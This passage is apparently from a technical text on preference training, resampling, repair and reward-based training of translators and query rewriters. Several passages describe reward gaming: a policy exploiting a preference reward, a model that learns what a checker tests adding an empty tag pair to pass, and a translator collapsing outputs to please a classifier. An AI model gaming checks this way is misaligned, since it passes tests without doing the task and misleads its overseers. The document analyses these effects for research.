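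A signal taken from use needs no such guess. Suppose the two translations of the Boston request will be used to train a German assistant. A reader will probably choose A because it is better German, but B might be just as useful for training, or more useful if customers talk that way. Correct tag placement matters more, and a reader who is attending to the German may overlook a swapped pair of tags. An assistant that already works in German would expose the swap by labelling Boston as the departure city. But if it finds the right slots in both sentences, its labels provide no evidence that B sounds clumsy.

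Human preferences can contain some evidence from use, such as when a programmer runs two programs before choosing between them. But a confident wrong answer can persuade people, and is less likely to get past a program that checks the flight.

### Changing the training step or the labeller

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) keeps the human comparisons and does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty. That formula gives the policy's probabilities in terms of the rewards, and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

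r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for two outputs with the same prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the rest of the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen translation and halves that of the rejected one, the implied preference for the chosen one rises from one-half to two-thirds. The drift penalty remains, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, because the starting model is still in the formula.

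*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results as good as or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning. The main drawback of standard DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the policy gets no feedback on the new outputs it would write as it changes. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO for this reason.

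Another way to save on human labelling is to have a language model compare the responses. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes two responses and an AI judge picks the better one according to a written list of principles. These choices then train a reward model or the policy, as human choices would. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that AI labels can match human ones for summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost, though any bias in the judge carries over into the training.

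Some newer systems skip the comparison and have an AI judge score each output against a list of criteria, or rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to generate the rubrics automatically. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions, using another model's rubric scores as the reward. On 500 other questions, the model outperformed a copy trained on rubrics from an earlier method at every point they measured. Although experts wrote the rubrics for this test, the same judge model scored both the training outputs and the test answers, so a quirk of the judge could have inflated both sets of scores.

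### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

RLHF was the main part of InstructGPT's training. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now describes it as one part of a longer process, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. For example, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, used checkable problems for most of its reinforcement learning, then finished with a round that combined those problems with preference reward models. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models, then combining their skills in a single model.

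Preference pairs are also used beyond chat. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that developers trained with DPO to do research with search tools. To prepare it for later reinforcement learning, they divided its past attempts into decision points and paired a better next step with a worse one, such as looking something up versus answering without looking. An earlier round of DPO had improved the model's reasoning and handling of different languages but slightly worsened its coding and writing.

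Chang and colleagues describe in the most detail where RLHF fits in training. Their recipe has eight stages, and RLHF comes last. Mathematics and coding, whose rewards are hardest to game, come straight after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers left the preference reward until the end so that the policy would have less time to learn to exploit it. They included it because answers had been getting longer without getting more useful during the earlier stages, and none of those stages had checked the final text for harmful or incoherent content.

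The team collected no new labels for this stage. They took 75,815 prompts from a public dataset, ignored the human preferences that came with them, and used a publicly available reward model to score the policy's answers, with a deduction for excessive length. On a test of open-ended questions, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older model, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing result was still below the 60.3% of the version released by the base model's developer, so the large gain partly made up for a weak starting point.

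Training on the prompts before filtering out faulty examples made the model worse at coding and instruction following. A second dataset, with more complex instructions, was hard for the reward model to score consistently, and scientific reasoning got worse. The team also excluded prompts that tested instruction following or tool use, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints. Translating a sentence while keeping three pairs of tags around the right words is a small task of that kind, though a program can at least count the tags exactly.

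## Regenerating, repairing and selecting outputs

The simplest use for a tag count, or any other automatic check, is to reject a bad translation and ask for another. A developer can do this even with a model that another company owns, and can change the check at any time. But the model will keep dropping tags just as often, and the developer will keep paying for extra attempts.

### Three procedures

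*Resampling* means drawing a fresh output from the same prompt after a failure. For the Boston request, it works like this:

1. The model translates the tagged sentence.
2. The checker accepts or rejects the translation.
3. After a rejection, the model translates the sentence again, with no mention of the failure.
4. The loop stops at the first acceptance, or when the number of attempts reaches a cap.

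The tag-count loop of Hoscilowicz and colleagues is resampling of this kind. It needs a temperature above 0 and, because some sentences may never pass, a limit on the number of attempts. When a sentence reaches the limit, the developer can drop it, send it to a human translator or, as in CALICO, keep the English original.

If every attempt fails and the checker gives scores, the system can return the attempt with the best score. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2024) uses this rule. In its example, the model has to write a six-word sentence and produces sentences of two, five and three words. The loop returns the five-word sentence rather than the last one.

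*Repair* changes step 3. The next prompt includes the failed translation and usually the reason it failed, such as "the tags around the day are missing". The check determines how specific the reason can be. A tag count can show which pair is missing, and an agreement check can show that the assistant mistook Boston for the destination.

*Best-of-N* selection generates N outputs, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the checker can only accept or reject, the developer can pick at random among the accepted outputs, as CALICO did. This returns a correct output exactly as often as resampling with a cap of N. Resampling uses less compute because it stops at the first accepted output, but best-of-N is faster when all N outputs are generated at the same time. With a graded score, best-of-N can also select a good output over a barely acceptable one. However, it keeps the highest-scoring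 output even when all of them are poor, so a developer who wants to reject such cases must also set a minimum score.

### How many accepted outputs are correct

Three probabilities determine how far a developer can trust an accepted output:

- p, the chance that a draw is correct
- t, the chance that a correct draw passes the check
- f, the chance that a wrong draw passes the check (a false acceptance)

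A draw is correct and passes with probability pt. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

and since each draw passes with probability pt + (1 − p)f, the loop needs 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) draws on average. The table shows the results for a checker that passes every correct output (t = 1) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3).

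| Chance that a draw is correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 59% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 27% | 2.7 |

A checker that gives good results with a good translator will give poor results with a bad one. The developer might not notice, because the loop still finishes after fewer than three draws on average with the bad translator.

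The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. A draw that is correct with probability 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1, and passing the check multiplies the odds by t/f, here 3.33, which gives 5 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they rise only to about 1 to 2.7. Rejecting correct outputs also matters, because a lower t reduces the multiplier and increases the number of draws needed. If the checker passed only half of the correct outputs, the 83% in the table would fall to 71%.

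The value of f depends on the translator as well as the checker. If the checker counts tags, f is near 0 for a model whose only mistake is dropping tags, and 1 for a model whose only mistake is swapping the cities. A value of f measured with one model may therefore be wrong for the next.

### Why more draws do not help

The number of draws does not appear in the formula. More draws make it more likely that some output passes, but an output that has passed is no more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a cap of N draws. Writing s for pt + (1 − p)f, the chance of returning a correct output is

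(pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

In the bottom row of the table, that chance is 24% with a cap of five and just under 27% with a cap of ten, and it never rises above 27.03%. Yet the chance that at least one draw is correct is 65% for ten draws and 99.5% for fifty. A correct translation is probably among the draws, but the checker can't distinguish it from the wrong ones that also pass.

This ceiling became a topic of debate when developers hoped that many attempts by a cheap model could match one attempt by an expensive model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this idea on short programming problems. It used the problems' original unit tests to decide which programs to accept, and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. It sampled at least 200 programs per problem from each model on one benchmark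 and 50 on another.

Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In several cases, a weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of extra draws could have closed the gap. Most of the effect came from programming problems with poor tests, so better tests would have helped more than extra attempts. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, imposes no such limit on accuracy.

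### Outputs that needed many tries

Requests differ in difficulty, and repeated failures before a pass are evidence that a request is hard. A translation that passes on the tenth draw is therefore less trustworthy than one that passes on the first. The two would be equally trustworthy if every request had the same p.

Suppose half the requests are easy (p = 0.6) and half are hard (p = 0.1), with the same checker as before. Most easy requests pass at once, so the ones still in the loop after a few draws are mostly hard:

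| Accepted on draw | Accepted outputs from hard requests | Accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 64% |
| 2 | 54% | 53% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% |
| 4 | 85% | 35% |
| 5 | 93% | 31% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics problems, where an answer can pass the checker even though its reasoning is wrong. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one passing and one failing answer, then had human experts judge a sample of the passing answers. The experts found that 28% were false acceptances when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models given the same task also found more errors in the later groups, but far fewer overall (12.6% and 24.4% in the last group), so a developer relying on either one would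 have badly underestimated the rate of false acceptances.

This pattern is a reason to keep the cap low even if extra draws cost nothing. In the example above, suppose a wrong translation does as much harm as a correct one does good. Accepting an output then helps on average only if it is more likely than not to be correct. This holds for the first two draws but not for later ones, so the best cap is two. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programs, with several levels of harm for a wrong answer. The best number of attempts was often under ten, even when they ignored the cost of computing. When the model was weak and errors did a lot of harm, it was sometimes zero, meaning the developer would do better not to use the model.

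Iyengar's figures show how much problems can vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answers 128 competition mathematics problems correctly in 27% of attempts on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

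### Checking again, or checking better

Drawing more outputs can't raise the ceiling, but checking each output several times might, depending on whether the checker's mistakes are independent. Suppose a language model judge accepts 30% of wrong outputs, and the developer takes the majority of three verdicts on each output. If every wrong output has a 30% chance of passing each check, the majority vote accepts only 21.6% of them, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 27% in the earlier example to 34%. But if 40% of wrong outputs are convincing enough to have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the rest never pass, the vote accepts 33.75% of wrong outputs and the correct share falls to 25%.

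Real judges can be closer to the second case. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. Taking a majority vote made the accepted answers less reliable on that benchmark, though not on a set of graduate-level science questions. In general, extra checks lower the ceiling if they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

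Best-of-N has a different limit on its accuracy, which is the share of top-scoring outputs that are correct, because as N grows the selected output nearly always comes from the top of the score range. That share can be much higher than the share of correct outputs among all accepted ones, or lower if the most convincing mistakes get the highest scores. Suppose a developer scores German translations by how many of the three slots an assistant finds. With enough draws, some translation will score three out of three, and best-of-N then amounts to choosing at random among the translations that pass a full agreement check.

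Since the best choice depends on p, t and f, Iyengar proposes measuring them on a small labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 outputs per task. A program then uses the formula to decide how many outputs to draw, which models to draw them from, and how much checking to do. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. Each fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

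### Whether the reason for failure helps

Resampling uses only the checker's verdict, while repair also tells the model why an output failed. That information might improve the results, but a repair loop also gives the model extra attempts, which help even without it. A fair test therefore compares repair with the same number of new samples. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming, where unit tests act as the checker and an error message gives the reason for the failure.

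*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison with three models. Each model wrote several first drafts. When a draft failed its tests, the model explained the error and wrote a new version, and every program counted toward the budget. On a set of 300 interview and competition problems, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems with ten first drafts and one repair of each as with 20 fresh drafts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh drafts. More first drafts make it more likely that one of them is nearly right, while ten repairs of a bad draft may all fail in the same way.

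Better explanations of the errors led to more successful repairs. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%, so GPT-4 was evidently better at using a good explanation than at writing one.

In small models, repair can be worse than starting again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three sizes of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 378 short Python problems. After a failed first attempt, the model had up to eight more, under one of four conditions. In the first it simply got the original prompt again. In the others it also saw its failed program, with a bare notice that the program was wrong, with the test results, or with the test results and an instruction to diagnose the failure before rewriting. The notice works like a placebo in a drug trial, because it has the form of feedback without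 the content. The share of problems solved, in per cent, was:

| What the model saw | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test results and diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Blind resampling clearly worked best at the smallest size, and the differences at 7 billion parameters are too small to mean much. The test results made no statistically significant difference compared with the bare notice at any size. Comparing repair only with the first attempt would have made the test results seem helpful. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on its first try, and repair with test results raised that by 12.2 points, but resampling raised it by 18.3.

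Verma's explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of a model to copy its failed program when the prompt includes it. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the prompt included that attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it did not. Adding solved examples of other problems had no measurable effect, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested even smaller models on 290 cases in which eight earlier draws had all failed. Four blind draws solved 26 of them, while four retries that showed only the failed code solved eight. Adding facts from the test run brought the total back to 26, so the facts seem to have helped only enough to offset the harm of showing the code. A generic notice in the same format did not help as much, although that result reversed in a small additional sample.

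### When the feedback is nearly perfect

Error messages are often vague, so repair might fail for lack of a good reason. Two studies removed that excuse.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested models on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and trivia. They gave a second model the correct answer, and the worked solution where one existed, and had it explain what was wrong with each attempt. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The first model then tried again, up to ten times in all. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. On the hardest mathematics test, even the best models ended 15 to 25% short of that level.

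The researchers had another model classify the failures that remained after ten rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Depending on the dataset, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude 3.7 not acting on clear and accurate feedback, rather than to faults in the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options, although trying each option once would have been enough. Results improved when the researchers sampled 25 answers and discarded any the model had already given.

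Still, on the mathematics test, Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.7 points higher with explanations than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Some of that gain may have come from hints, since someone who knows the solution can reveal most of it without stating the final number. The study also did not compare the results with newly sampled answers.

In the other study, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, the reasons were exact because a program generated them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text under rules that the program could check, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so exact feedback was enough for the strongest models on these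 tasks.

Among the rest, model size predicted performance poorly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large, averaged 56.0%. When different models revised the same drafts on a set of word-count tasks, Llama succeeded in 76% to 85% of cases and three models of similar size succeeded in 8% to 34%, so better first drafts don't explain Llama's lead.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of rule, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. The researchers tried deleting the earlier conversation when a model started repeating itself, keeping only the current draft and its list of violations. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the chance of escaping the repetition on the next step by 42 points, but raised final success by only 11 points, to 21.7%. Resampling would have removed the failed draft as well as the conversation, but this study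 did not compare against it either.

### Studies that found gains

Several 2026 studies reached more favourable conclusions about repair. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 programming problems that models had most often failed. After each attempt, the model saw the error message, or the failing input with the expected and actual output. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in Python on a single attempt, but with its best settings it solved 68.8% within ten. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept improving for many rounds, while the other two levelled off after one or two rounds.

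The study had no control that retried the problems without feedback, so its gains can't be divided between feedback and extra attempts. The researchers picked the problems because models had failed them, so some would have passed on a second attempt anyway. They also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 for the repeated attempts, which made them more varied.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, did include such a control for four of seven models. Each had either one attempt and up to four repairs, or five independent draws, on 164 Python problems:

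| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with resampling | Tokens with repair | Tokens with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Resampling did better than repair for the smallest model, while repair did better or tied for the others. The margins are small (four problems for the 70B model), and the methods used different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for resampling.

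The comparison overstates how many tokens repair saves, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling figure counts five draws for every problem. The 70B model solved about 83% of the problems on its first attempt, so resampling that stopped at the first passing program would have needed only one draw for most of them. In Verma's experiment, both methods stopped at the first passing program, and resampling used the fewest tokens at every model size.

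The best evidence for repair comes from *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026). The paper gave four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model six more attempts at problems they had failed to solve in an ordinary repair loop of six attempts. In one condition, the model was given its failed program with the value of each variable written beside the line that produced it (a *trace*). In the other, it generated six new programs from scratch.

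On BigCodeBench, a large set of practical programming tasks, the traces led to repairs for 299 of 1,014 failures (29.5%) and fresh draws for 227 (22.4%). The abstract gives 26.7% for the traces, which doesn't match these counts. The advantage of the traces was larger in bigger models, with repair rates of 29% against 26% at 7 billion parameters and 27% against 16% at 72 billion. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition problems, fresh draws led to 29 repairs out of 449 and the traces to 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

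### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to compare repair with. Repair nearly always beats stopping after the first attempt, and Zhang and Kothari's results show only this. Whether repair beats sampling the same number of new outputs depends on the model, the task and the budget.

The quality of a model's first attempts matters more than the model's size. Verma repeated the experiment with a second family of models and found that the harm from showing a failed program closely tracked how often the first attempt succeeded. A model that solved 20% of problems at first lost 13.8 points relative to resampling, and one that solved 71% lost 1.9. A strong model's failed program is often nearly right, so staying close to it does little harm. Strong models also gain less from new samples on the problems they fail, because they tend to repeat the same mistake. Both effects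 favour repair as models improve, which fits the results of Arimbur and of Adnan and Kuhn. The equal-budget comparisons all used models well behind the best of 2026, so the advantage of repair may be larger now, but none of these studies measured it.

How well repair works depends on the task, because only some failures reveal their cause. In Arimbur's experiments, models eventually fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, and about 45% of failures where the program ran but gave the wrong answer. Adnan and Kuhn explain the difference in terms of information. Finding one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits, and a pass or fail result supplies at most one. A trace supplies more, but it helps only if the program's underlying idea is right, and in competition problems it often isn't. LiveCodeBench also has hidden tests, for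 which the model learns only that one failed.

Early attempts produce much of the gain under either method. In Verma's experiment, about half of the possible gain came from the first two retries, and in Arimbur's, 76% to 95% came from the first two repairs. If more attempts are possible, Olausson and colleagues' results suggest using them to generate additional first drafts and repairing each one once.

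The same considerations apply to translating tagged sentences, although none of these experiments involved that task. If a German sentence has lost the tags around "Montag", the error is known exactly and the rest of the sentence may be fine, so one repair is worth trying. If an assistant returns the wrong intent, it is unclear which word caused the problem, or whether the assistant is at fault, so a new translation is probably better.

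Repair also carries a risk that blind resampling does not, because a model given the reason for failure learns what the checker tests. A model told that a pair of tags is missing could add an empty `<c></c>` at the end of the sentence, which would correct the tag count but still leave the assistant without a day for the flight.

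## Training a model on downstream performance

Resampling, repair and selection don't change the translator's weights. If a developer uses the checker's results to adjust those weights, more of the translator's first attempts should pass. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic checker instead of the reward model used in RLHF.

The term RLVR specifies only where the reward comes from, so the developer still has to choose an update rule. A common choice is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

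### The group-relative update

A reward of 1 means little on its own. A pass from a translator that nearly always passes is no news, while a pass from one that nearly always fails is worth imitating. GRPO takes account of this by sampling several outputs for the same prompt and comparing each with the group's average. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, write the comparison as

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / √(variance of R + δ),

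where R_i is the reward for output i and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the output's *advantage*.

Suppose an assistant that already understands German checks translations of the Boston request:

1. The translator writes four German versions.
2. The assistant finds the intended slots in only one of them, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing translation gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.
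4. The update makes the tokens of the passing translation more probable and the tokens of the other three less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

The rarer a result is within the group, the harder it pushes:

| Translations that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
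| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

When all four translations pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the translator learns nothing from the group. This is common when the probability p that a translation passes is close to 0 or 1. A group of four includes both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, which is 84% when p is 0.4 but only 8% when p is 0.02. Increasing the group size to 16 raises the 8% to 28%.

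An easy check also provides little training signal. In CALICO, 98.5% of the model's outputs passed the bracket filter. At that rate, all the outputs in about 94% of groups of four would pass and get the same reward, so the filter would be nearly useless as a reward even if many of the brackets were around the wrong words.

The formula also removes the scale of the differences between rewards. If δ is small, rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is convenient when rewards come on different scales, but it can let a meaningless difference strongly affect training.

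Credit is assigned just as coarsely within an output, because every token gets the same advantage. If the passing translation uses the clumsy "auf Montag", that phrase becomes more probable along with the correct tags. Unless the phrase helps the assistant, the effect should mostly cancel over many groups, since the phrase will turn up in failing translations too.

GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the output was sampled, and stops encouraging further change once the ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction (for example, above 1.2 for a good output or below 0.8 for a bad one). It also subtracts the same penalty as RLHF for drifting from a reference model.

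### Rewarding a translator

Researchers were training translators on task rewards well before GRPO. In *Source-Critical Reinforcement Learning for Transferring Spoken Language Understanding to a New Language* (2018), Bai, Zhou and colleagues set out to train an English assistant from 3,000 labelled Chinese requests about phone calls, navigation and music. General-purpose translation mistranslated the slot values, turning one person's name into "white sunshine". They therefore replaced each slot value with a symbol such as `$contact_name`, translated the rest of the sentence, and then replaced the symbol with an English name.

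The translator sometimes lost a symbol or confused two of them, such as the ones for song and artist. To correct this, the researchers rewarded it for the share of the source sentence's slots, counted by type, that it kept in the translation. They sampled one translation of each sentence and subtracted from its reward the reward for the model's default translation, which is produced by always taking the most likely token. This baseline serves the same purpose as the group average in GRPO. The reward is a consistency check, much like the tag count of Hoscilowicz and colleagues, and is computed without an assistant. It requires labelled Chinese sentences but no human translations.

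The share of slots that survived rose only from 97.0% to 98.1%, but the slot F1 of an assistant trained on the translations rose from 93.0% to 97.2%. When the translator had learned the symbols from 90 human-translated sentences instead of 1,200, F1 rose from 83.9% to 91.1%. The share of surviving slots is a poor way to compare different methods. A version that marked the slots with parentheses kept 98.6% of them, more than the best system, but its F1 was 91.9%.

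Bai and colleagues also found that 30 or 60 steps of reinforcement learning raised slot F1 by more than seven points but made the assistant worse at identifying a request's domain, such as music or navigation. Identifying the domain depends on the words around the slots, which the reward did not take into account. Another 40 steps of ordinary training on human translations reversed this decline, and the resulting model did better on every measure than one given the same 40 steps without reinforcement learning.

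In *Machine Translation for Machines*, Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model using feedback from a downstream classifier. The model translated German and Italian tweets into English, and the classifier labeled them as positive or negative. The reward was the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, a graded measure of agreement. For each tweet, the model generated five candidate translations and trained on the one with the highest reward.

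The classifier's F1 rose from 83.2 to 84.4 for German and from 81.6 to 84.5 for Italian, close to the 85.1 it achieved on the English versions of the tweets. Training on a single random candidate per tweet gave smaller gains. The average reward did not rise during that training, so the gains probably came from exposure to tweets rather than from the classifier's feedback.

The translations had become useless to a human reader. Positive tweets came out as "I'm happy" or "It's good!", negative ones as "I'm sorry", and the overlap with human translations was close to zero. Yet the classifier did better on tweets that the translator had never seen, so the translator must have learned to recognise sentiment and to produce English that conveyed only that.

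A reward based on slots leaves less room for this, because the German sentence has to contain Boston, Denver and Monday in the right roles. But it doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. If the assistant can label "von Boston nach Denver Montag" correctly, a complete sentence earns no higher reward. How much of the meaning the trained model preserves depends on how much of it the downstream task uses.

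### Writing for a search engine

Search queries suit this kind of training better because they don't need to read well. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) trained only a small model, which turned questions into web searches. A search engine found pages, and ChatGPT read them and answered the question. The reward depended on whether ChatGPT's answer was right and whether the pages contained the correct answer.

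The researchers first fine-tuned the rewriter on ChatGPT's own rewrites, keeping those that had led to a correct answer, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. On one set of questions that require several facts, 30.5% of answers were correct when searching with the original question, compared with 32.4% without searching. Accuracy was 32.8% with ChatGPT's rewrites and 34.4% with the trained rewriter's. On another set, the trained rewriter increased the share of searches that found the answer from 76.4% to 82.2%, but correct answers rose only from 45.8% to 47.8%. A reward based on the final answer depends on the reader model as well as on the query.

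Later work bases the reward directly on search results. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, used GRPO to train query rewriters for the internal documents of a Korean telecoms company. To avoid human labelling, they had a language model read each document and invent a situation and a question that required that document, so the right document was already known. The reward was nDCG@3, which depends on the right document's rank in the top three results. With one right document, first place scores 100, second place 63, third place 50 and anything lower 0.

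The team trained a separate rewriter for each of four search systems. One matches exact words, another compares meanings, a hybrid combines the two, and the last searches images of pages. They then tried every rewriter on every system:

| Rewriter | Keyword search | Semantic search | Hybrid search | Page-image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw query) | 72.90 | 74.09 | 81.93 | 73.84 |
| Untrained | 20.01 | 25.56 | 26.99 | 73.53 |
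| Trained on keyword search | 79.66 | 56.43 | 72.39 | 41.30 |
| Trained on semantic search | 10.28 | 71.02 | 65.45 | 42.29 |
| Trained on hybrid search | 74.61 | 72.76 | 81.20 | 77.60 |
| Trained on page-image search | 21.44 | 27.92 | 27.07 | 82.10 |

When a rewriter was used with a system other than the one it was trained on, the results were worse than with the raw query in ten of twelve cases. In the most extreme case, the rewriter trained on semantic search scored 10.28 on keyword search, compared with 72.90 for the raw query.

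Not all of that drop is due to specialization, because the untrained rewriter also fell to 20.01. A small model evidently ruins long queries for keyword search when it rewrites them without feedback. But training on semantic search raised the rewriter's semantic search score by 45 points and halved its keyword search score, which does look like specialization. The hybrid rewriter is the exception, perhaps because its reward already depended partly on keywords, though it also helped with page images.

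For a developer, the relevant comparison is with the raw query, and only two of the four rewriters beat it. The ones for semantic and hybrid search recovered nearly all the performance lost to rewriting but still did worse than the original query. Cha and colleagues suspect that the semantic system was trained on few queries as long as the rewritten ones. The successful rewriter for page images repeated key phrases and kept adding that some feature "must be expanded", wording a customer would be unlikely to use.

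Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the documents instead, which a developer can do once, before any query arrives. For example, their model adds plain-English comments to code so that a plain-English search will find it. To reward a rewrite, they replace only that document in the collection and measure how the rankings change. The reward includes queries that the document should not answer, so a rewrite that makes it appear in irrelevant searches earns a lower reward.

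With one of OpenAI's embedding models as the search system, the average nDCG@5 on code and page images rose from 58.35 to 67.94. The rewriting model's rewrites scored 64.23 before training, so more than half of the gain needed no training. The trained rewrites were also specialized, but much less than the queries of Cha and colleagues. On page images, training against a Qwen search model raised the score of a larger Qwen model by 1.4 points and lowered that of the smaller OpenAI model by 1.1.

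The ranking reward often gives different rewrites the same score, because many rewrites don't change the ranking. It still did slightly better in a comparison on code searches than a reward based on the document's similarity to the query, which changes with nearly every rewrite. The average score was 77.3 with the ranking reward, 76.4 with the similarity reward, and 75.1 without training. The similarity reward did worse because a document can become more similar to a query and still rank below a competitor.

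### When the outputs are training data

So far, the downstream system has stayed fixed and scored each output immediately. The running example is harder because the German sentences are training data for an assistant. Their value can be measured only after the assistant has been trained on them, so computing a reward that reflects it requires a training run.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built such a system in June 2025 and called it SEAL. Its task is to absorb a passage of text well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it. There are two loops, one inside the other:

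1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, five times over.
2. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the passage and each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory, and its accuracy is the score for the list it learned from.
4. In the outer loop, the software fine-tunes the original model on the best list for each passage, so that it writes more lists like those. Then the process starts again.

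After two rounds with 50 passages each, the results on new passages were as follows (per cent of questions answered correctly):

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

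Accuracy on single passages rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Using implications accounted for 6.2 points of that gain, and the outer loop added the other 7.3. With the outer loop, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote slightly better training data for itself than GPT-4.1 did, and clearly better data when it had to learn 200 passages at once.

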